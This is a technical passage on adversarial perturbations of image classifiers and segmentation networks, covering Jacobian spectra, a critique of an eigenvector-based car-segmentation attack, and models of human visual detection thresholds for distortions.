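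The factor of 2 allows for the worst-case effect of curvature over that distance. So a shared subspace is dangerous when it overlaps with most images' gradients and most images are close to the decision boundary, which means the danger again depends on both gain and margin.

For a random subspace of dimension $k$ in an image with $n$ values, $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a single direction on CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is the 1/55 given earlier for random noise. The overlap grows quickly with $k$, which helps explain why some attacks succeed using only queries to the model. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that changes as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 coordinates in an ImageNet photograph, chosen at random, and succeeds more than 98.6 per cent of the time. A random subspace of that size has $\alpha\approx0.105$, so the perturbation needs to be only about 9.5 times as long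 as the unrestricted one.

An attacker with access to gradients can do better by choosing the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of $\eta$ over many images. If the top $k$ eigenvalues sum to $s$, the overlap falls below $\alpha$ for at most a share $(1-s)/(1-\alpha^2)$ of the images. With $s=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this limit is 27 per cent. With $s=0.1$, the limit is practically useless, so the guarantee only helps when a few eigenvalues dominate the spectrum.

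If every image had exactly the same gradient direction, that direction would be an ideal universal perturbation, but the covariance matrix would be zero, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Averaging $\eta\eta^\top$ without first subtracting the mean avoids this problem and is closer to Khrulkov and Oseledets's stacked matrix.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on small networks, including one that separates the handwritten digits 0 and 8. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and an attack along its eigenvector fooled the networks at a rate above the predicted minimum. Dohmatob and colleagues treat one-dimensional subspaces as universal perturbations, but their definition lets the attacker choose the sign and length for each image. A truly universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image, so it may fool the networks less often.

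### Are the vulnerable directions also the useful ones?

The theory explains why overlapping gradients are dangerous, but not why the gradients overlap. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that they overlap because the shared directions are the features the network uses to recognise its classes. On this view, the network is easy to fool along these directions because it relies on them to classify accurately.

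They first find directions along which the decision boundary curves. For each class, they use DeepFool to move images from other classes to the boundary, estimate the curvature there numerically, and average the result over images. They then vary an image's component along one of these directions and plot the class scores.

The curves in the plots have nearly the same shape for very different images. They are roughly symmetric, so either adding or subtracting the same pattern changes "bird" to "frog". The patterns are low-level textures with no obvious connection to the class. The scores hardly change along directions where the boundary is flat.

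The symmetry explains why stacking gradients works better than averaging them. Suppose the frog score varies with the amount $z$ of some pattern as $z^2$, so its slope is $2z$. The slope is 2 for an image with $z=1$ and $-2$ for an image with $z=-1$. The average slope is zero, but the average squared slope is 4, and the singular vectors of a stacked matrix depend on squares. Jetley and colleagues found that the singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations served the same purpose as the curvature analysis and took much less computation.

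Next, they projected the images onto a few of these directions and measured the network's accuracy. A relatively small number of strongly curved directions often recovered most of the accuracy, on both training and test images. The flattest directions contributed very little. Most of the length of existing adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, lay in the subspaces most useful for classification. DeepFool could still fool the network when confined to the less useful directions, but it needed much longer perturbations.

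This also explains why universal perturbations tend to push images of all kinds into the same few classes. If a direction represents evidence for one class, adding enough of it should produce that class whatever the image shows.

If the argument is right, removing the vulnerable directions should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking each one and enlarging it again before passing it to AlexNet, an early image classifier. They computed the perturbations for the unmodified network, then scaled them by different factors.

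| Reduced size (pixels a side) | Clean accuracy | Fooled, original length | Fooled, 2 times | Fooled, 5 times | Fooled, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Longer perturbations undo most of the protection that shrinking the images seems to give for a small loss of accuracy, and even the longest are only about 2 per cent as long as the image. An attack designed for the combined system also works as well as before. The fooling rates count any departure from the prediction on the original photograph, including changes that shrinking causes by itself. This probably explains why the rate at the original perturbation length rises as the images get smaller.

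Part of Jetley and colleagues' conclusion is true almost by definition, because classifying an image and changing its classification both require directions to which the network responds. The informative findings are that these directions are so few, many images share them, and they work on unseen images. The last finding counts against the idea that adversarial vulnerability is merely overfitting.

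Jetley and colleagues' account of universal perturbations fits the evidence better than an explanation based on a theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which the network need not have learned any special directions. Suppose that the region of one class is bounded and that its images are spread evenly through it. In many dimensions, almost all of the region's volume lies near its surface, so a small shift carries most points outside. For a ball in 3,072 dimensions, a shift of a tenth of the radius in any direction moves at least 97 per cent of the points out. But photographs are not spread evenly. If this were the main mechanism in real networks, random patterns would also work about as well as calculated ones, but they do not.

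A more serious difficulty is that a direction can be useful without being fragile. Two classes might lie at $\pm10$ along one direction and at $\pm0.1$ along another. A classifier that uses either direction alone is perfectly accurate, but changing its decision takes a perturbation of length 10 if it uses the first and only 0.1 if it uses the second. Accuracy therefore doesn't require vulnerability. A network's vulnerability depends on which of the useful directions it relies on, and nothing in ordinary training favors the robust ones.

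Jetley and colleagues claim that suppressing a network's responses must reduce accuracy unless its architecture or training changes more fundamentally. Adversarial training is one such change, and its effect on accuracy varies. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 percentage points in the seven-layer network and by 4.5 in the Wide ResNet, and made both much more robust. Both networks used the same images, so the images alone did not determine the size of the trade-off.

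## What do the leading eigenvectors do to a segmentation network?

A segmentation network's Jacobian can have eigenvectors, unlike a classifier's. Shibata and colleagues used these eigenvectors to attack a network that finds cars in street scenes, and compared the eigenvalues with the SSIM between the original and perturbed images. The attack worked, but directions with smaller eigenvalues did more damage than the leading one, the opposite of what the linear approximation predicts.

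### A pattern that reappears in the output

The network takes a colour photograph and returns, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a car. Each pixel has three input numbers and one output, so the full Jacobian has three times as many columns as rows. Shibata and colleagues make it square by adding the same pattern to the red, green and blue channels. An image of $n$ pixels then has $n$ adjustable numbers and $n$ outputs, and $J$ is the sum of the Jacobians for the three channels.

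If $Jv=\lambda v$, a step of length $\delta$ along $v$ gives

$$f(x+\delta v)\approx f(x)+\delta\lambda v.$$

The pattern added to the photograph reappears in the map of car probabilities, multiplied by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, brightening a pixel by 0.01 as part of the pattern raises the car probability there by 0.1, while with $\lambda=-10$ it lowers the probability by the same amount. Shibata and colleagues call such a pattern a penetrative perturbation because it passes through the network, whereas random noise tends to fade inside it.

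An attacker only needs the output to be wrong, so the change in the output doesn't have to repeat the perturbation's pattern. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) derives the small perturbation that raises a network's squared error most. This perturbation is the leading eigenvector of a symmetric matrix built from products of derivatives, which makes it a singular vector of the error's Jacobian, not an eigenvector of $J$. The eigenvectors of $J$ have the advantage that an attacker can look for them using queries alone.

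### The attack on car segmentation

Shibata and colleagues trained a U-Net on 367 street scenes from the CamVid dataset and attacked it on 233 others. A U-Net shrinks an image to extract features and then enlarges the result to full size. The shrinking half of this one was an image classifier called EfficientNet-B3. Each image had 184,320 pixels, so building one Jacobian column by column would take 368,640 runs of the network.

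Their solver usually converged in two rounds, with 39 evaluations on average. That may mean 39 products $Jv$, or 78 runs at two per product. This would fit the documented default in SciPy, the software library they used, which is 20 vectors for a search of this kind, because two rounds would need 20 products and then 19 more. Even 78 runs would be thousands of times fewer than 368,640.

To measure the damage, they used the Dice score. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the network labels as car and $G$ is the set that really are, then

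$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two sets share no pixels. If a car covers 10,000 pixels and the network marks 8,000 of them plus 2,000 pixels of road, the score is 0.8.

Dice depends heavily on object size. Missing 50 pixels of a 100-pixel car gives a score of 0.67, while missing 50 pixels of a 10,000-pixel car gives 0.997. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns that this skews averages over images, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) advises against Dice when object sizes vary widely. Cars in street scenes vary widely in size, so a few distant ones can pull the average down.

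The leading eigenvalues of the 233 images ranged from −30.5 to 28.3. Shibata and colleagues scaled each image's leading eigenvector to a fixed length and added it to the image. For comparison, they separately added uniformly distributed random noise of the same magnitude. They repeated the test with other sizes of EfficientNet.

| Network | Dice, random noise | Dice, leading eigenvector | SSIM, leading eigenvector |
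|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| B1 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| B2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| B3 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| B4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The noise gave an SSIM of only 0.11, so the eigenvectors changed the images far less by this measure while doing far more damage. The damage varied between images. On B3, the Dice scores under attack had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the network must still have found the cars fairly well in some images. Shibata and colleagues give no Dice scores for clean images, so it is unclear whether the noise did any harm.

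Random noise is also a weak comparison because it covers the whole picture, while the eigenvectors are concentrated around the cars. Noise of the same length confined to the same area would have been a fairer control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern and how much from concentrating it around the cars.

### Was the perturbation small?

Shibata and colleagues set the length to $\delta=0.002n$, which is about 369. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a root mean square of 0.86 per pixel in each channel. They do not state the units, and the answer changes completely with them:

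- If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this is less than one grey level. Random noise that faint should leave SSIM close to 1, not 0.11, so this reading is unlikely unless the SSIM calculation assumed the wrong range.
- If they run from 0 to 1, the typical change is 86 per cent of the distance from black to white. It would be surprising for a network to score 0.83 under noise that strong.
- If the images had already gone through the usual preprocessing, which divides by the standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values (a little under a quarter of the range), the change is about 49 grey levels.

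The script *camvid.py* provides some evidence for preprocessed units. It is a user's copy of an example script for the segmentation library that Shibata and colleagues cite. It pads images to 384 by 480 pixels, a total of exactly 184,320, and normalises them before they reach an EfficientNet-B3 U-Net. It also adds random noise to some of the training images, which would help to explain why noise did so little damage if Shibata and colleagues did the same. But the script isn't their exact code, because it segments pedestrians as well as cars.

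A perturbation this large can still have a high SSIM if it leaves most of the picture unchanged, because SSIM is an average over small windows. If the windows that the eigenvector disturbs score 0.11, like those under random noise, and the rest score 1, an average of 0.86 means that it disturbs about 16 per cent of the picture. If the whole perturbation falls in that area, the typical change there is about 2.5 times the typical change over the full picture, or roughly 125 grey levels in preprocessed units. This estimate is rough, but it shows why an SSIM of 0.86 does not mean that the picture has barely changed.

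Much smaller perturbations can fool segmentation networks when the attacker has access to gradients. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) searches for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that makes a network mislabel at least 99 per cent of the pixels. This is harder than attacking a classifier, because every pixel adds a condition, and a Cityscapes street scene has more than 2 million pixels. The attack increases the penalty on pixels that are still correct, shrinks the largest changes, and gradually drops the 1 per cent of pixels that are hardest to get mislabelled. For every network tested on Cityscapes, the average perturbation changed no pixel value by as much as one grey level. The comparison with Shibata and colleagues is loose because the networks and images were different, but it suggests that a perturbation of length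 369 is much longer than necessary.

### Images with small eigenvalues

Shibata and colleagues plotted the SSIM of each perturbed image against the real part of its leading eigenvalue. SSIM tended to be lower where the eigenvalue was below about 2 in magnitude. They infer that, on some images, this perturbation cannot deceive the network without significantly changing the image.

The plot does not show whether these images are hard to attack, because every perturbation had the same length. Testing that would require finding the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, which Shibata and colleagues did not measure. SSIM compares the original and perturbed photographs without using the network's output, so the low scores reflect the pattern's shape and position.

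The sigmoid function at the end of the network, which turns a score $z_i$ for each pixel into a probability $p_i$, may account for the relation. Row $i$ of the Jacobian is $p_i(1-p_i)$ times the gradient of $z_i$, so an eigenvector must satisfy

$$v_i=\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\lambda}\,\nabla z_i^\top v.$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about 0.001 where the network gives a car probability of 0.001, and 0.25 where it gives 0.5. The pattern therefore tends to be faint where the probability is near 0 or 1 and strong where it is near 0.5, which is often along the outlines of cars. This fits Shibata and colleagues' observation that the perturbations gather around the cars.

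The eigenvalue $\lambda$ in the denominator also affects the pattern, which has to stay very faint at confident pixels when $\lambda$ is large but can spread over them when $\lambda$ is small. In a street without cars, the network may be confident everywhere, which would give both a small eigenvalue and a spread-out pattern with low SSIM. Such an image may or may not be hard to attack, because we can infer little from a small derivative about the distance to a different decision, as with the Fisher information matrix of a confident classifier.

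The threshold of 2 also depends on the unknown units. Rescaling the pixel values from the range 0–1 to 0–255 would divide every eigenvalue by 255 without changing the network's behaviour.

### Why did weaker directions do more damage?

Shibata and colleagues expected later eigenvectors to have less impact, since the linear approximation multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue. They tested this on EfficientNet-B3 with perturbations of equal length. The eigenvalues in the table come from one example image, while the other columns are averages over the test set.

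| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue, one image | SSIM | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −14.5 | 0.860 | 0.251 |
| 2nd | −11.7 | 0.838 | 0.201 |
| 3rd | −10.2 | 0.822 | 0.145 |
| 4th | 9.53 | 0.799 | 0.129 |
| 10th | −6.87 | 0.707 | 0.109 |
| 20th | −5.62 | 0.590 | 0.095 |

Based on the eigenvalues, the 20th eigenvector should have had about 40 per cent of the effect of the first. Instead, it did more damage, leaving a Dice score less than half as high as the first did. It also changed the photograph more, as measured by SSIM.

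Shibata and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they give two reasons why the perturbation does not reappear in the output as the formula predicts. The step may be too long for the linear approximation, and the sigmoid may limit the output. Both are right, and the approximation fails by a wide margin. For the example image, it predicts that the leading eigenvector changes the output by $369\times14.5$, or about 5,300. But a probability can change by at most 1, so the whole map can change by at most $\sqrt{184{,}320}\approx429$. The prediction for the 20th eigenvector, about 2,100, is also impossible, so the eigenvalues do not indicate the size of the effect at this step length.

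Once the output saturates, the pattern's spread may matter more than its strength. By the same rough calculation as before, an SSIM of 0.590 corresponds to disturbing about 46 per cent of the picture, compared with 16 per cent for the leading eigenvector. After a perturbation has reduced the predicted probability to zero in part of a car, making it stronger there has no further effect, but spreading it more widely can erase more of the car. The formula for $v_i$ allows patterns with smaller eigenvalues to spread more widely, which would explain why SSIM and Dice fall together.

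Dice also depends on how many pixels change class. Suppose that a car has 1,000 pixels, each with a car probability of 0.9, and that pixels below 0.5 count as road. Lowering the probability of 100 pixels by 0.9 changes the output by a length of 9 and reduces Dice from 1 to 0.95. Lowering the probability of 300 pixels by 0.5 changes the output by a slightly smaller length, 8.7, but reduces Dice to 0.82. The eigenvalue measures the length of the output change, so it can rank two perturbations differently from Dice even when the linear approximation is accurate.

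Another possibility is that the eigenvector's sign was wrong for some images. Both $v$ and $-v$ are eigenvectors, and Shibata and colleagues do not describe choosing between them. If the leading eigenvector has the same sign all over a car, one choice erases the car and the other mostly raises probabilities that are already high. The solver returns perpendicular vectors, so if the leading one has a single sign, any other that covers some of the same pixels must have both signs. It can then erase part of the car whichever choice is made. This would also explain why the variance of the Dice scores fell from 0.110 for the first eigenvector to 0.039 for the 20th, although variance also tends to shrink as an average approaches zero.

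### Were they eigenvectors at all?

Shibata and colleagues applied SciPy's `eigsh`, a solver for symmetric matrices, to a Jacobian that is generally not symmetric. SciPy has a separate function, `eigs`, that includes routines for general real matrices, according to code comments reproduced in landlab's *Source code for scipy.sparse.linalg.eigen.arpack.arpack*. These routines need only products of the matrix with real vectors, even when some of the eigenvalues are complex. Shibata and colleagues argue that no other kind of solver is usable because networks accept only real inputs, but the `eigs` routines meet that restriction.

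The two-by-two matrix from the first section shows how much can go wrong:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1. According to SciPy's documentation, `eigsh` uses a form of the Lanczos method, which multiplies a starting vector by the matrix, splits off the new perpendicular part, and repeats. Starting from $(0,1)$, the product is $(10,1)$, which has a component of 1 along the starting vector and 10 along $(1,0)$. The next product, $J(1,0)=(2,0)$, has a component of 2 along $(1,0)$ and none along $(0,1)$. But the method assumes symmetry, so it uses 10 for that last component instead of 0. It therefore finds the eigenvalues of

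$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which are about 11.5 and −8.5. Neither is close to a true eigenvalue, one has the wrong sign, and the other is even larger than the matrix's largest gain of 10.2. Starting from $(1,0)$ instead, the method stops at the correct value of 2.

How much this affects the published eigenvalues depends on how asymmetric the network's Jacobian is, which Shibata and colleagues did not measure. Tightening the solver's tolerance from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-12}$ barely changed the average results, with Dice staying between 0.25 and 0.26. That is mildly reassuring, but a strict tolerance cannot correct a wrong assumption of symmetry. Numerical precision is another concern. To estimate $Jv$, they moved the image by a length of only 0.0001, or about $2\times10^{-7}$ per pixel for a pattern spread over the whole picture. If the network used 32-bit arithmetic, that is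 close to the smallest difference it can represent between numbers near 1.

### Spectra of other image-to-image networks

Most newer work on the spectra of image-to-image networks concerns denoisers, where the use of eigenvectors is easier to justify. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) uses a denoiser whose output is the gradient of a single function. Its Jacobian is therefore a matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues contain large-scale features of the image, while those with the smallest look like noise, which the denoiser discards. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) found similar behavior in ordinary denoisers. Most singular values were close to zero in several architectures, including a U-Net, and the leading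 singular vectors captured features of the clean image.

A large eigenvalue in these networks may indicate useful sensitivity as well as vulnerability. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* compared three image generators, using 100 photographs at each noise level. The better generators had larger eigenvalues, although their denoising errors were almost indistinguishable. A large response along the right directions seems to help a denoiser produce varied, sharp images.

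*Net2Net* (2025) measures how far a denoiser's Jacobian is from symmetric by dividing the squared Frobenius norm of $J-J^\top$ by that of $J$. This ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and about 1.9 for the two-by-two example. Of six denoisers, DRUNet came closest to 0, while four, including the widely used DnCNN, had clearly non-symmetric Jacobians. Computing this ratio column by column would be slow for a large image, but Hen and colleagues estimate asymmetry using only products with $J$ and $J^\top$.

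Anyone with access to the car-segmentation network's gradients could run the same check. A general solver could find the true eigenvectors, and power iteration on $J^\top J$ could find the leading singular vectors. For each direction and both signs, they would start with a step short enough for the linear approximation to hold, compare the change in the output with the eigenvalue, and lengthen the step until Dice falls by a set amount from its value on the clean image. If the leading eigenvector changes the output most at short lengths but not at longer ones, saturation and spread explain the reversal. If it is weaker even at short lengths, the published eigenvalues are probably wrong. Adding random noise of the same strength to the same pixels would show whether the attack needs eigenvectors.

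Shibata and colleagues also suggest blending several eigenvectors to make the perturbation less conspicuous, but they did not try it. For classifiers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025) combines right singular vectors, adjusting the mixture until several chosen classes have the highest scores in a chosen order. A segmentation attack could similarly adjust its mixture to reach a given Dice score with the smallest change in grey levels.

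## When can people see a perturbation?

People, like networks, respond more strongly to some changes in an image than to others. A person's visual system therefore has its own spectrum, and whether they can see a perturbation depends on that spectrum rather than the network's. An attack succeeds unnoticed if it changes the network's decision but stays below the person's detection threshold.

### Detection thresholds

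We model a person as a noisy observer, as Berardino and colleagues do. The observer's average response to an image $x$ is $h(x)$, and the noise in every entry of the response has a standard deviation of 1. The person's Fisher information matrix (FIM) is then $H=J_h^\top J_h$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. We call $\sqrt{u^\top Hu}$ the person's sensitivity in the unit direction $u$. It is the counterpart of a network's gain.

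Experimenters often measure thresholds with a two-alternative forced-choice test. They show the original image and a distorted copy in random order, and the person must say which one is distorted. Since "I can't tell" is not an allowed answer, people with the same eyesight should score about the same, however cautious they are. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, and the threshold $T(u)$ is the length of the distortion at which the person is right 75 per cent of the time.

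A distortion of length $\alpha$ along $u$ changes the average response by about $\alpha\sqrt{u^\top Hu}$. The person has to compare two noisy responses, and the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Someone who makes the best possible use of the responses is therefore right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sqrt{u^\top Hu}}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This reaches 0.75 when the expression in brackets is 0.674, which gives a threshold of $\beta/\sqrt{u^\top Hu}$ with $\beta\approx0.95$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $u^\top Hu=\lambda$. Real people make imperfect use of their responses, so

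$$T\ge\frac{\beta}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

We don't know the noise in a real visual system, so we don't know $\beta$, but it cancels when we compare thresholds along two directions. If people's thresholds exceed the bound by the same factor in every direction, the threshold along the least noticeable eigenvector should be $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$ times the threshold along the most noticeable one. For example, if the largest and smallest eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, the two thresholds should differ by a factor of 100.

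Berardino and colleagues start from a more general bound, $\beta\sqrt{u^\top H^{-1}u}$, which they apply to every direction. It agrees with the formula above along eigenvectors but is higher in other directions, where an observer who knows what change to look for can detect changes smaller than the bound. For a direction halfway between two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 100 and 1, the bound is $0.71\beta$, but the best observer can detect a change of $0.14\beta$. This doesn't affect their experiment, which tests only eigenvectors.

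### Networks as models of an observer

Berardino and colleagues replace the unknown $h$ with a layer of a network, compute the layer's most and least noticeable eigen-distortions, and test whether people also find the first easier to see than the second. They used six photographs from the Kodak set. In each trial, a person saw the original and the distorted photograph for one second each, with half a second of blank screen between them, and chose the one that looked more distorted. Each distortion was tested in 120 trials, and a staircase procedure adjusted the distortion's strength from trial to trial.

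Their score for a model is the natural logarithm of a ratio, averaged over people and photographs. The ratio is the human threshold for the distortion the model predicts to be least noticeable, divided by the threshold for the one it predicts to be most noticeable. Thresholds of 20 and 2 give a score of 2.3. The $\ell_2$ norm treats all directions alike, so it predicts a score of zero. A higher score is better because the ratio is largest for the extreme eigenvectors of the person's own $H$. The score depends only on the directions a model picks, so a model can score well even if its eigenvalues predict the wrong ratio.

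The first test used six layers of VGG16 and ten observers. Early layers predicted human sensitivity better than deep ones. People detected the distortions predicted to be most noticeable more easily when they came from deeper layers, as they should with a good model of vision. But they generally also detected the distortions predicted to be least noticeable more easily, which made the ratio between the two worse.

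So a network's strongest directions can be highly visible. An adversarial perturbation along such a direction escapes notice only if it is short, and it can be short because the network's gain in that direction is high. The plenoptic tutorial gives an informal example from an early layer of another classifier, ResNet18. The leading eigen-distortion is easier to see than the weakest. It has fairly coarse detail and occupies one part of the image, while the weakest resembles fine noise spread over the whole image. However, these results concern hidden layers, and the directions that most affect the logits may look different.

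### Good ratings, bad thresholds

Berardino and colleagues tested whether a model does better when trained on human judgements. They fitted several models to TID-2008, a database of distorted images with human quality ratings, and showed the models' eigen-distortions to 19 observers.

One model was an ordinary convolutional network with four layers and 436,908 parameters. A second used the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, with one learned weight per layer. The third, called On-Off, had only 12 parameters and was based on the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. It filtered the image for spots brighter or darker than their surroundings, then divided each response by the local brightness and again by the local contrast, a process known as gain control. Three simpler versions of On-Off left out parts of it.

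| Model | Correlation with ratings of unseen images |
|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.86 |
| Weighted VGG16 | 0.84 |
| On-Off | 0.82 |
| Without the "off" channel | 0.83 |
| Also without contrast gain control | 0.74 |
| Without any gain control | 0.66 |

On-Off is slightly worse than the two networks by this measure, but it was clearly better on the eigen-distortion test. On that test, the networks did somewhat worse than VGG16's early layers, which were not trained on quality ratings. Even the version of On-Off with a correlation of 0.74 did better than both trained networks and every layer of VGG16.

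The two tests disagree because they use different distortions. A rating database contains a fixed set of distortions, such as blur and compression, and a flexible network can learn to rank those without learning how people see. Eigen-distortions are computed from the model itself, so they tend to expose its largest errors. An adversarial attack that uses a learned measure of visibility to limit its perturbation searches for that measure's errors in much the same way.

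The experiment used six photographs and two directions per photograph, so it tested very few of the possible distortions. It is stronger evidence that the networks were wrong than that On-Off is right in general.

### How to hide an attack

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should look for directions in which the network is sensitive and the person is not. Write $J$ for the network's Jacobian, as before. For a fixed human response, $v^\top Hv=1$, the attacker wants to maximise the squared network response, $v^\top J^\top Jv$. Setting the derivative of $v^\top J^\top Jv-\mu(v^\top Hv-1)$ to zero gives

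$$J^\top Jv=\mu Hv.$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix would make it an ordinary one, which would mean assuming that people are equally sensitive to every direction. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ shows that $\mu$ is the squared ratio of the network's gain to the person's sensitivity, so the best direction is the one with the largest $\mu$.

Suppose the network and the person share the same two eigenvectors, and the attacker needs to move the network's output by 3.

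| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network gain | 10 | 5 |
| Human sensitivity | 4 | 1 |
| Gain divided by sensitivity | 2.5 | 5 |
| Length needed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Human response | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Direction 1 is better per pixel unit, but direction 2 is better per unit of visibility. An ideal observer detects a response of 0.95, the threshold derived above, three times out of four. The perturbation along direction 1 is above this threshold, while the one along direction 2 is below it despite being twice as long.

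To change a decision, the attacker has to bring a margin $m$ to zero. If the margin has gradient $w$, the smallest human response that achieves this, to first order, is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{w^\top H^{-1}w}},$$

and the perturbation points along $-H^{-1}w$. This is the earlier formula for the least perturbation with lengths measured in units of visibility. With $m=3$, $w=(10,5)$ and the sensitivities in the table, the shortest perturbation has length 0.27 and causes a human response of 0.97, just above the threshold. The least visible one has length 0.48 and causes a response of only 0.54.

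The formula fails if the person does not respond at all to some directions, such as patterns too fine for the eye to resolve at a given distance. If the network has any gain along such a direction, $\mu$ is infinite, and as long as the linear approximation holds, the attacker can lengthen the perturbation without making it visible.

The main practical difficulty is measuring $H$. *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2023) estimates that recovering $H$ for an image of 100 by 100 pixels would take on the order of 300,000 threshold measurements, assuming that only 30 directions matter to the person. At about two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours per person. An attacker therefore has to use a model of human vision in place of $H$, and the search tends to pick directions whose visibility the model underestimates. If the model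 put the person's sensitivity to direction 1 at 1 instead of 4, the attacker would choose direction 1, expecting a ratio of 10, and the person would see the perturbation.

### Choosing between models of vision

The generalised eigenvalue problem can also help researchers find a better stand-in for $H$. Zhou and colleagues put one model of human vision on each side of the equation. The solutions with the largest and smallest $\mu$ are the two directions for which the models' predictions of relative sensitivity differ most. A person then compares the original image with two perturbed copies, one for each direction, and says which change is more noticeable, which favours one of the models.

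Two small networks learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, one trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and the other with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They reconstructed the digits about equally well. On 200 images, two participants' answers favoured the network with mostly zero weights 78 and 80 per cent of the time. This is a clear preference from very few people, and it only ranks the two networks against each other, so both could still be poor models of vision.

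*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (ICLR 2025) extends the method to any number of models. For a pair of image changes, $u$ and $v$, it computes the logarithm of each model's sensitivity to $u$ divided by its sensitivity to $v$. The principal distortions are the pair for which this number varies most between models. If three models have sensitivities to $u$ and $v$ of 4 and 1, 2 and 2, and 1 and 4, their log ratios are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Measuring a person's ratio for the same pair would then show which model is closest. A model's overall scale doesn't affect its ratio.

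Comparing four models takes eight eigen-distortions, or twelve distortions if researchers apply Zhou and colleagues' method to each of the six pairs. The principal distortion method takes only two for all four models, and researchers could then discard the worst models and repeat the process with the rest.

The method separated the four models of early vision far better than random distortions did. The paper then scales the two distortions so that a given model is equally sensitive to both, and compares their visibility by eye. The full model and the simplest one, which has no gain control, come closest to human vision by this test. The paper describes this as consistent with the earlier thresholds. That is true for the full model, but the simplest model's success is surprising because Berardino and colleagues found that predictions improved as they added components. Each pair of distortions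 gives only one number per model, so a poor model can match a person's number by chance.

The method found differences between image classifiers that accuracy scores would not show. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of a photograph, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as sky. This held across 100 photographs and for networks trained on images with altered textures, so the difference seems to come from the architecture. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions, training mattered more than architecture. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to a pattern resembling unstructured noise, while most layers of adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges.

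A person would probably notice these two kinds of change at different strengths. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025) did not measure human thresholds in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry*, but list such experiments as future work. Their method therefore shows how the networks differ from one another, but not yet which of them better matches human perception.

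### Visible changes that a network ignores

The opposite failure occurs when a person sees a change clearly but the network hardly responds. We can look for such changes by swapping the roles of $H$ and $J^\top J$ in the generalised eigenvalue problem. There are many candidates because most input directions have no first-order effect on a classifier's logits, and people can probably see at least some of them.

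Ignoring a visible change is often correct. A network that recognises dogs should give the same answer when the light changes or the lawn behind the dog turns brown. Ignoring a change is an error, often called excessive invariance, when the change alters the correct answer. If someone gradually redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8 and the logits stay the same, the network is wrong about the 8. The singular values can't distinguish these cases because they describe only how the network responds to a change, not how it should respond.

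The Jacobian at one image also gives only the first step of a large change, such as turning a 3 into an 8. A search for such a change has to recompute the zero-gain directions along the way, as *Model-centric Data Manifold* did in its MNIST experiment.

Berardino and colleagues suggest two reasons why the distortions that VGG16's deep layers respond to least were so visible to people. The network may have learned to discard too much information, or its architecture may force it to. The last layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some directions in image space must have zero gain whatever the weights.

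When a layer has more than one zero-gain direction, it has no single "least noticeable distortion". The tutorial for plenoptic shows this with a model that has 25 inputs and 10 outputs. An exact calculation and power iteration gave the same leading eigenvector but different weakest ones. Both were correct, because any linear combination of zero-gain directions also has zero gain. The one that power iteration returns depends on its random starting vector. People may find some zero-gain directions much easier to see than others, so measuring a human threshold for only one of them is a weak test of the layer. A better test would search the zero-gain directions for the one that people see most easily.

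Even when the smallest eigenvalue is unique, power iteration can be slow to find it. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and we subtract it from the diagonal, each round multiplies the directions with eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0001 by −99.99 and −99.9999. These factors are so close that power iteration would need about 10,000 rounds to reduce the share of the unwanted direction, the one with eigenvalue 0.01, by a factor of 2.7.

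### What people notice in small perturbations

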